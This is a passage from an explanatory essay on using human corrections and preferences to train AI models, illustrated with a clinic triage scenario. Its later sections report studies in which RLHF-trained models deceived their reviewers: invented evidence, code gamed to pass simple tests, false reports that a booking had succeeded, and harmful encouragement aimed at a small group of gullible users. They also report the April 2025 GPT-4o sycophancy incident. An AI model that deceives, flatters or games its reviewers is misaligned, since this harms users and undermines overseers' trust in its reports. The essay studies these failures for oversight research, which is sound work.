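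Every annotator in the contest's test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether a system could predict how a new nurse would label a case, let alone what patients would think. Patients don't label anything, but they may have the strongest opinions on what counts as urgent.

### The argument over consensus

People who want to keep disagreement say that consensus erases minority judgements. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly accounted for people outside the majority. The same work found that, on average, over a third of annotators disagree with any decision to call a comment toxic, even after allowing for careless labels. Like voting, discussion can silence people, and Cabitza and colleagues mention those who feel intimidated in group debates.

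Cabitza and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, with weaker evidence. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them, and they conclude that the majority represented everyone poorly. But the same pattern would appear if each radiologist were right 89% of the time and they made their mistakes on different images. The majority would then almost always be right, and keeping the dissenting labels would mostly preserve mistakes.

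People who adjudicate can point to cases where someone made an oversight and nobody's values are at stake. In Krause and colleagues' study, the doctors' most common error was missing a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Adjudicators also reply that an action needs one decision. The clinic must either phone a patient or not, and a distribution of labels gives little help to a nurse with a list to work through.

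The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because jury learning also produces a single decision, without storing only one label. The first reply is strong when a fact could settle the dispute, as is probably true of most disputes at the clinic. But it doesn't apply to the nurse who would leave the man of 88 alone. Calling her label an error would overrule her without saying so. Developers who train chatbots on people's preferences face the same problem when the votes split.

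### One dataset for both purposes

A clinic's database can preserve disagreement and still provide a single answer. The adjudication procedure already stores the first labels, the reasons and the ruling, and the clinic can add who made the ruling and which version of the guidelines applied. For the man of 88, the record might hold two labels for "urgent" and three for "not urgent", a reason for each, and a doctor's ruling that his usual doctor should phone within two days. Developers can train on the ruling if they need one answer, or use the first labels if they want to predict disagreement. Cabitza and colleagues also recommend recording the annotators' expertise and confidence, and the conditions in which they worked.

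The same record can be used to compare a model with the doctor's ruling or with the split among the nurses. Suppose three of five nurses mark another message urgent, and the doctor agrees. Models that score it 0.95 and 0.6 both match the ruling, but only the score of 0.6 matches the split. A clinic choosing a model to sort its phone list should give the ruling more weight. If it wants to know which messages to send to a second nurse, the split is more useful.

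Most adjudication procedures collect two or three labels per message and ask for more only when those conflict. Even if the clinic stores every label, that is too few to estimate a distribution, and undisputed messages have no recorded reasons for their labels. To study disagreement properly, the clinic would need many nurses to label the same blind sample independently.

The stored first labels will also include careless mistakes, and somebody has to decide which labels to remove. If the majority decides, it can dismiss a minority's view as carelessness. Letting each nurse withdraw her own label, as in VariErr's second round, and keeping the withdrawn label with a note is safer. After the guidelines change, the old labels still accurately record what nurses thought under the old guidelines, but the developers shouldn't count them as votes on the new ones.

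Records of individual judgement also create a risk for the nurses. A model that predicts how each nurse will label a message could help a manager identify those who dissent most. Nurses who expect this may label as they think the majority will, and the clinic will then lose the independent judgements it was trying to keep. The clinic could replace names with codes and keep managers from seeing which code belongs to whom, though on a ward with four nurses people could easily guess.

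## Turning corrections into a better model

A stored correction doesn't change the model until developers train on it, and how they train depends on the kind of correction. A corrected label gives the right output. Other corrections give the next step in a task, or only indicate which of two answers is better.

| Route | What the model receives in training | What training pushes it towards |
|---|---|---|
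| Corrected labels | A message | The reference label |
| Corrected actions | A situation that the model itself reached | What an expert would do there |
| Preferences | A request and two answers | A higher score for the answer that people preferred |

### Corrected labels

The dizzy man's message goes into the training data with the label "urgent". Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −ln(p), where p is the score the model gives to the reference label. The model gave "urgent" a score of 0.35, so the loss is 1.05. If the score had been 0.02, the loss would be 3.9 and the message would change the model more. That is useful when the label is right. But if a nurse mistakenly changes a label that the model had confidently got right, the error shifts the model just as strongly toward the wrong answer, so corrections that contradict a confident model are worth checking before training.

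The developers need the labels that nurses confirmed as well as the ones they corrected. Suppose the model mislabeled 60 messages in one week and the nurses corrected them all. A new model trained on those 60 messages alone could fit them perfectly by reversing the old model's answers.

*CosmicMan* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used rounds of label correction to describe photographs of people for an image generator. A model answered up to 70 questions about each photograph, such as how long the sleeves were. In the first round, people answered all the questions for a sample of photographs. The team retrained the model on their answers and tested it on a separate set with reference labels. In later rounds, people skipped any question on which the model was more than 85% accurate. The team reports that overall accuracy rose by at least 30% and that people did about 1% of the work that labelling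 everything by hand would have taken.

The 85% rule suits a dataset of six million photographs better than it would suit a clinic. The rule could leave up to 900,000 of the photographs with a wrong answer to a single question, which may be acceptable for an image generator. The clinic's model was 94% accurate in the week when it missed 30 of 100 urgent messages, so the nurses would already have stopped labelling under this rule.

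### Corrected actions

When a model takes several steps in a row, each step affects the situations that come after it, whereas labelling one message has no effect on which message arrives next.

Suppose the clinic wants a model to question patients before a nurse reads their messages, and trains it on transcripts of nurses questioning patients. A nurse would ask the dizzy man about his tablets and then about falls, but the model asks what he has eaten, and he describes his breakfast. No nurse ever had this conversation, so the transcripts contain no example of how to get from breakfast back to the near-fall, and the model's next question may well be worse.

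Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". They call a rule for choosing actions a *policy*. The procedure is:

1. An expert does the task, and the developers train a first policy to imitate the expert.
2. The policy does the task, and the developers record the situations it gets into.
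3. The expert says what he or she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation, which may not be the last one.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

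Two bounds show why it matters whose situations the training data cover. Let T be the number of steps in the task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If a policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the *expert* reaches, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

A mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case it causes mistakes at every later step. This worst case occurs in some tasks, so nobody can prove a better bound without further assumptions.

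Now let ε be the error rate in the situations that the *policy* reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

For a conversation of 20 questions and an error rate of 1%, the first bound on the extra cost is 4. The second is only 0.2 if an expert could limit the damage from any wrong question to a single step (u = 1). But if a wrong question makes the patient close the chat, no expert can repair the damage, and u could be as high as 20. The second bound would then also be 4.

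An error rate of 1% is also harder to reach in the policy's own situations than in the expert's. DAgger is a method for finding a policy with a low error rate in its own situations. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies meets the second bound, give or take a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so it stays high if no available policy can imitate the expert well. The proof also assumes that the expert's share of the actions shrinks quickly, that each round supplies unlimited data, and that the training loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one lowest point). A second version of the proof doesn't assume unlimited data but requires more rounds. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover language models.

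The method worked well in two video games. In a racing game, a policy that only imitated a human driver kept falling off the track, however many laps it trained on. The laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training, with one lap of new data per round, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only imitated the program got stuck once it was right up against an obstacle. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but by training on the expert's answers for those situations, later policies learned how to get out.

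Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the policy predicts a word one letter at a time and uses each prediction to help with the next. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%, probably because a wrong prediction changes little of the policy's next input.

Language-model agents drift in the same way on long tasks such as fixing software. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that the situations an agent faces become less like the expert's as a task goes on. To correct this, it has the agent start the task and a stronger model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns by a student model and a teacher model, then trains the student on what the teacher would have done at each turn. On a standard set of software repairs, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way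 scored 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than students given the best alternative training.

In both methods the expert is a model, which can answer at every turn for hours. Few nurses would do that, and a nurse may not know what to ask in a conversation she would never have let happen. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. The clinic would have to collect the first rounds from volunteers playing patients, since it can't test a poor policy on sick people to find out where it goes wrong.

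### Turning an edit into a preference

Suppose the clinic's model also drafts replies. It writes to the dizzy man: "Dizziness is a common side effect. Please mention it at your next check-up." The nurse replaces the second sentence with "Because you nearly fell, a nurse will phone you this morning."

The developers can train the model to write the edited reply, treating the edit like a corrected label. Or they can store a *preference pair*, which consists of the man's message, the edited reply as the preferred answer, and the original draft as the rejected one. The pair also shows what was wrong with the draft. Both replies have the same first sentence, so they differ only in the advice.

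An edit shows only that the nurse thought the new reply was better than the draft, not that the new reply is good. She may have stopped as soon as it was acceptable. A nurse who fixes a comma produces the same kind of pair as one who removes dangerous advice, unless somebody records how serious the problem was. If nurses mostly add sentences, the preferred reply will be longer in nearly every pair, and a model could learn that longer is better. Drafts that nurses send unchanged produce no pairs, although they may be good examples to imitate.

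### Fitting scores to votes

To train on preferences, developers need to turn choices into numbers. They usually do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. The win rate depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

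A *reward model* is a model that developers train on people's preferences to score outputs. It reads a request and an answer and produces r. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The developers then use the scores to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, but it may learn to win reviewers' approval instead of answering well.

Now suppose 100 people compare two replies to the man of 88 who has stopped taking his heart tablets. Reply A urges him to come in. Reply B accepts his decision and offers a call if he wants one. Sixty people prefer A and 40 prefer B. If the developers train on all the votes, the loss is the same as for a message that three of five nurses marked urgent. It is lowest when P, the predicted probability that a person prefers A, is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If they train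 only on the verdict that A won, the loss is −ln(P), which keeps falling as the gap grows:

| Gap between A and B | Loss on all the votes | Loss on the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

Because the second loss sets no limit, the size of the gap depends in practice on the developers' settings, such as when they stop training, rather than on how divided people were.

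Adjudication discards the size of the majority, so a vote of 60 to 40 produces the same training example as a unanimous one. This does no harm if the 40 misread the man's message and would change their minds on a second look. But if they read it carefully and thought he was entitled to refuse treatment, the example is misleading, because the chatbot will learn to urge such patients to accept treatment as firmly as if everyone had agreed.

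Majority voting exaggerates the gap even when a reward model also learns from many similar pairs, where some verdicts go the other way and limit it. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of preferring the reply that urges treatment. With one vote per pair, the fitted gap is 0.41. With the majority of three votes, that reply wins 65% of the pairs and the gap is 0.61, and with the majority of nine, it wins 73% and the gap is 1.01. If the clinic pays for more votes per pair but keeps only the majority verdict, the fitted gap becomes a less accurate measure of how people disagree.

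Even training on every vote doesn't record who disagreed, because the formula gives each answer one score for everybody.

### The data engine behind Segment Anything 3

Meta built a large correction loop for Segment Anything 3 (SAM 3), a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call the loop a data engine. For images, it works like this:

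1. One model proposes phrases for an image, and another outlines the objects that match each phrase. After the first phase, SAM 3 itself draws the outlines.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each outline.
3. A verifier checks whether the accepted outlines cover every matching object.
4. People correct the cases that fail this check, using an older model that turns their clicks into outlines.
5. The team retrains SAM 3 on the results and uses the new version for the next proposals.

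In the first phase, people did all the verifying. The team then trained Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also read images, on their decisions, and Llama took over most of the verifying. So people's judgements trained both the model that proposes outlines and the model that checks them. The team retrained SAM 3 six times in the second phase and seven times in the third, and concentrated on images and phrases that the current version handled badly. These included phrases for which SAM 3 outlined something even though the named object was not in the image.

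Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same pairs of images and phrases, all about food and drink:

| Seconds of human work per pair | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw everything | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from the model's outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People verify, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Models verify, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

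Model verifiers cut the average time per pair from 50 seconds to 23. That average assumes that the object is absent in 88.5% of pairs, as in the team's training data, and about three-quarters of the saving came from these pairs, where there was nothing to outline. When the object was present, the verifiers saved about a quarter of the time. Giving people the model's outlines saved almost no time. Splitting the job into small checks helped much more, and a clinic could do that without training a verifier.

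The gains did not carry over to video. People who checked and corrected the model's outlines took 40% longer than people who started from scratch, but they found 9% more objects.

The model verifiers were about as accurate as people, where a decision counts as right if it matches the majority of the other people who judged the same case. The models were right on 77.7% of outlines, against 75% for people, and on 81.1% of checks for missing objects, against 81.8%. A model that has learned people's shared mistakes would also do well on this test.

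SAM 3's score on the team's main benchmark rose from 21.4 after the second phase to 54.4 after the third, while people score about 73. The corrections don't explain the whole gain, because the third phase also added 15 outside datasets and 1.7 billion pairs that models had labelled without human help. In a separate experiment that gives a better idea of what people contributed, Carion and colleagues trained a lighter version of the model separately on human-corrected data and on purely machine-labelled data. On images of a kind that both datasets covered, it scored 49.0 with the human-corrected data and 42.5 with the machine-labelled data, a difference they attribute to the missing human correction.

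The team also had to deal with phrases that annotators understood in two ways, such as "large circular shape". Training on both kinds of label taught the model to give both outlines at about 50% confidence. This reflects the labels accurately but is useless to somebody who wants one outline. The team therefore gave SAM 3 two alternative outputs. For each example, training adjusts only the output closer to the label, so each can come to represent one interpretation. Another component picks between them when somebody uses the model. This reduced overlapping outlines by 15%. The method suits phrases with two acceptable readings, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to phone the man of 88.

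### When a better model is a worse partner

Each round ends with a new model, and developers usually release it if it scores higher than the old one. But a nurse who has used the old model for months has some idea of where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how an update can make that knowledge misleading. They define the *compatibility* of an update as the share of items the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

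compatibility = items both models get right / items the old model got right

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 messages right. The new one gets 90 right but gets 8 of the original 80 wrong, so its compatibility is 72 / 80, or 90%. It fixes 18 of the old model's 20 errors, but 8 of its own 10 errors are new.

Suppose a nurse had learned to recognise the 20 messages that the old model got wrong, and rechecked only those, so that all 100 final labels were right. The update improves the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. But if she keeps rechecking only those messages, she will correct the 2 remaining old errors and miss the 8 new ones, and the number of correct final labels will fall from 100 to 92.

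Bansal and colleagues tested this by having paid online workers play a game about sorting objects on an assembly line. An AI assistant called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Workers could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

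After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For other workers, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Workers earned more after a compatible update. Those who got an incompatible update had to relearn Marvin's weaknesses, so they earned less than workers whose Marvin had never improved.

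Relearning is easier in the game than it would be in the clinic, because workers saw the result of every decision immediately and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. A nurse may never hear what happened to a patient whose message she left at "not urgent". But she can read the message and judge it herself, whereas the workers could not judge the objects at all.

Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger dataset always improved performance, but compatibility with the earlier models ranged from 40% to 76%. The dataset grew 25-fold, so a clinic that adds one month of labels to a large collection would probably see less disruption.

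Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors when retraining:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on items the old model got right)

With λ = 1, an item the old model got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong. Raising λ improves compatibility but lowers accuracy, though only slightly at first. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this also teaches it the old model's mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, with gains that varied widely between them. For a clinic whose nurses share one model, one penalty for everyone is simpler and fits guideline G14's advice to update cautiously.

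### Lost answers in newer models

More recent papers call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The rate of negative flips among the items the old model got right is 1 minus compatibility. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in updates to open language models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, a teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which counts the weekday classes for only one day.

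Such losses were common. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, depending on the update, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong, so that a system could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped. No single signal worked best for every update. The lost answers were not just the ones the old model had barely got right. Sheng and Lu did not test models that reason at length before answering, which may behave differently.

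Updates can also change how a model judges. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with people's. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact matches from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions, but raised them from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Even when an update improved the overall match, the newer version got some grades wrong that the older one had got right. If the clinic uses a language model to settle its nurses' disputes, it should retest the model against the doctor's rulings after every update.

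Changing the set of labels can also make a model lose answers it used to get right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that these errors, called negative flips, are most likely when an update adds categories, because the old categories then have less room between them. If the clinic splits "urgent" into "phone now" and "phone today", it should expect the new model to fail on some messages that the old one sorted correctly. Protecting the old categories can make the model worse at the new ones.

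*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other ways to reduce negative flips, such as combining several models, limiting the flip rate during training, or running both the old and new models and choosing between their answers for each item. Before trying any of these, the clinic can run both models on its blind sample and read the messages that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure for compatibility. If the new model gets 8 wrong out of the 80 that the old one got right, the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%. But if most of those eight messages come from patients on new tablets, the clinic already knows enough to warn its nurses, or to keep using the old model for those patients until the next round.

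## When reviewers cannot tell a right answer from a convincing one

A nurse who compares two drafted replies prefers the one that looks better to her. That reply usually is better, which is why training on preferences works. But a reward model trained on her choices also learns to repeat her mistakes. When wrong answers can look right, more training on the reward model's scores can increase reviewers' approval without increasing the share of correct answers.

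Suppose the clinic's model drafts 100 replies, 80 of which give sound advice, and a nurse has a minute to check each one. She approves all 80 sound replies and 10 of the 20 bad ones, so the approval rate is 90%. Training might raise that rate by improving the advice, or by making the bad replies more convincing, for example by adding "in line with current guidelines" to them. If the nurse then approves 16 of the 20 bad replies, the approval rate rises to 96%, but the advice is no better and six more patients receive bad replies.

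Reviewers who cannot tell a right answer from a convincing one reward both equally, so what the model learns depends on which is easier for training to find. A model may lack the knowledge to give good advice about a rare drug interaction, but it can learn to sound confident without it. The problem should therefore be worst on questions that are hard for both the model and the reviewer.

The clinic can't tell from its approval rate that the nurse has gone from approving 50% of the bad replies to 80%. To measure that share, it needs someone with more time or better evidence than she had to identify the bad replies.

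### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well human reviewers could tell right answers from convincing ones. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on a reward that stands in for people's judgements. The researchers chose two tasks for which they already had reliable answers.

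In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

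Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the researchers imitated how reviewers test programs. Reviewers in a pilot had written two or three simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem.

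| Change after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

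With the task-specific reward, the reviewers did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. One reviewer cited an argument's made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free-to-read journals as a reason for agreeing with it. Wrong programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

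Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. These models became correct more often, and reviewers' approval of their wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, and that training a model doesn't inevitably make its mistakes more convincing.

The programming result is the least surprising, because the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, and it learned to do so. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because nobody designed that reward to exploit the reviewers' weaknesses. But the models were small and are now about three years old, and the reviewers in the reading task were poor judges even before the models were trained on these rewards. A stronger model would get more of these questions right and have fewer mistakes to disguise, but those that remained would probably be on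 harder questions, where reviewers need the most help.

### Training on users' clicks

Paid reviewers usually judge answers to somebody else's question, but a user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a reply about her own life. What she wrote about herself is part of the model's input, so the model can learn to treat users differently according to what each of them rewards.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained Meta model that rarely behaved harmfully in their tests before this training. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. After training, the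 model often told them that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges to do harmful things, such as taking drugs or stealing. Williams and colleagues first had every user reward encouragement, and within a few rounds of training the model was encouraging users to act on these urges. They then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the result did not depend on this particular cue.

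A developer could easily miss this behaviour, because average ratings would be excellent and nearly every conversation would be fine. If 2% of users were gameable, a random sample of 80 conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of including none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with that share of gameable users scored about the same as the original.

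The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. They made ordinary safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

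Williams and colleagues used no real users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training can lead a model to single out a small group of users who reward harm, but not how many real users belong to such a group.

The same thing could happen in the clinic even if no patients are gullible. If patients rate the replies they receive, the dizzy man may well prefer "this is a common side effect" to "please come in today", and he would click thumbs-up before he found out whether the advice was safe.

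### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

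OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A dedicated test for flattery before release | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, despite its testers' unease, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

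The user trial could not have settled the matter. OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. An update that makes a model better at pleasing people should do well in such a trial. The testers used a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery.

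By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users opt in to trying models early. It also committed to blocking releases for behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

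The case involves real users and a far larger model than the academic experiments, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders cannot tell from the two accounts how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following flattering advice, but a person who never learns the advice was bad may stay satisfied with it for years.

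### Critics that look for mistakes

If reviewers miss mistakes because they have too little time or knowledge, a second model could point them out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built such a model at OpenAI and described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

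Training a critic on people's approval could produce criticism that is convincing but not correct, so McAleese and colleagues gave the raters known bugs to check it against. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of each altered program. Critics trained without these inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

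To compare CriticGPT with people, the researchers had contractors write critiques too. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some also wrote critiques by starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to.

| Who wrote the critique | Real problems found | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewest | Fewest |
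| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so the team's advantage came mainly from rejecting false alarms rather than finding bugs the critic had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside its critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference may be due to persuasion, because the contractors with a critique had just read an argument for a lower rating.

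The inserted bugs were harder to find than typical model errors, and the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted ratings would be better, because that would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce new ones.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A critic's opinion can sway the reviewer in the same way as a pre-label. Showing her the relevant evidence and leaving the decision to her might avoid this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared the two kinds of help at Google DeepMind.

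In one study, raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by splitting each into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning from them to a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

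Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives their accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

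Verdicts with reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The fact-checker could still choose misleading quotations, but each one came word for word from a web page that raters could open. The AI may also have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case a rater who saw only the evidence could do better.

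Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt them. The same was true of showing them search results without selected quotations.

When people who saw the quotations decided the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the full output with a verdict and a confidence score made raters significantly less accurate. An aid that helps the clinic's new nurses could therefore make them less accurate a year later.

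### Help from newer models

Fact-checking suits this kind of help because a web page can often settle the question. Results on other tasks have been less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. People mostly adopted the model's correct answers and caught few of its mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

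In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of tasks that matter for supervising AI, such as spotting a lying model or an unsafe plan. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, and for each item they took the most common answer among three people. One group had no help, while another saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short justification. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to avoid steering people towards the model's top answer.

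The percentages that Shi and colleagues report work out as follows for 1,000 items:

| | No help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
| Only people right | 127 | 71 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| **People's accuracy** | **62.5%** | **61.7%** |

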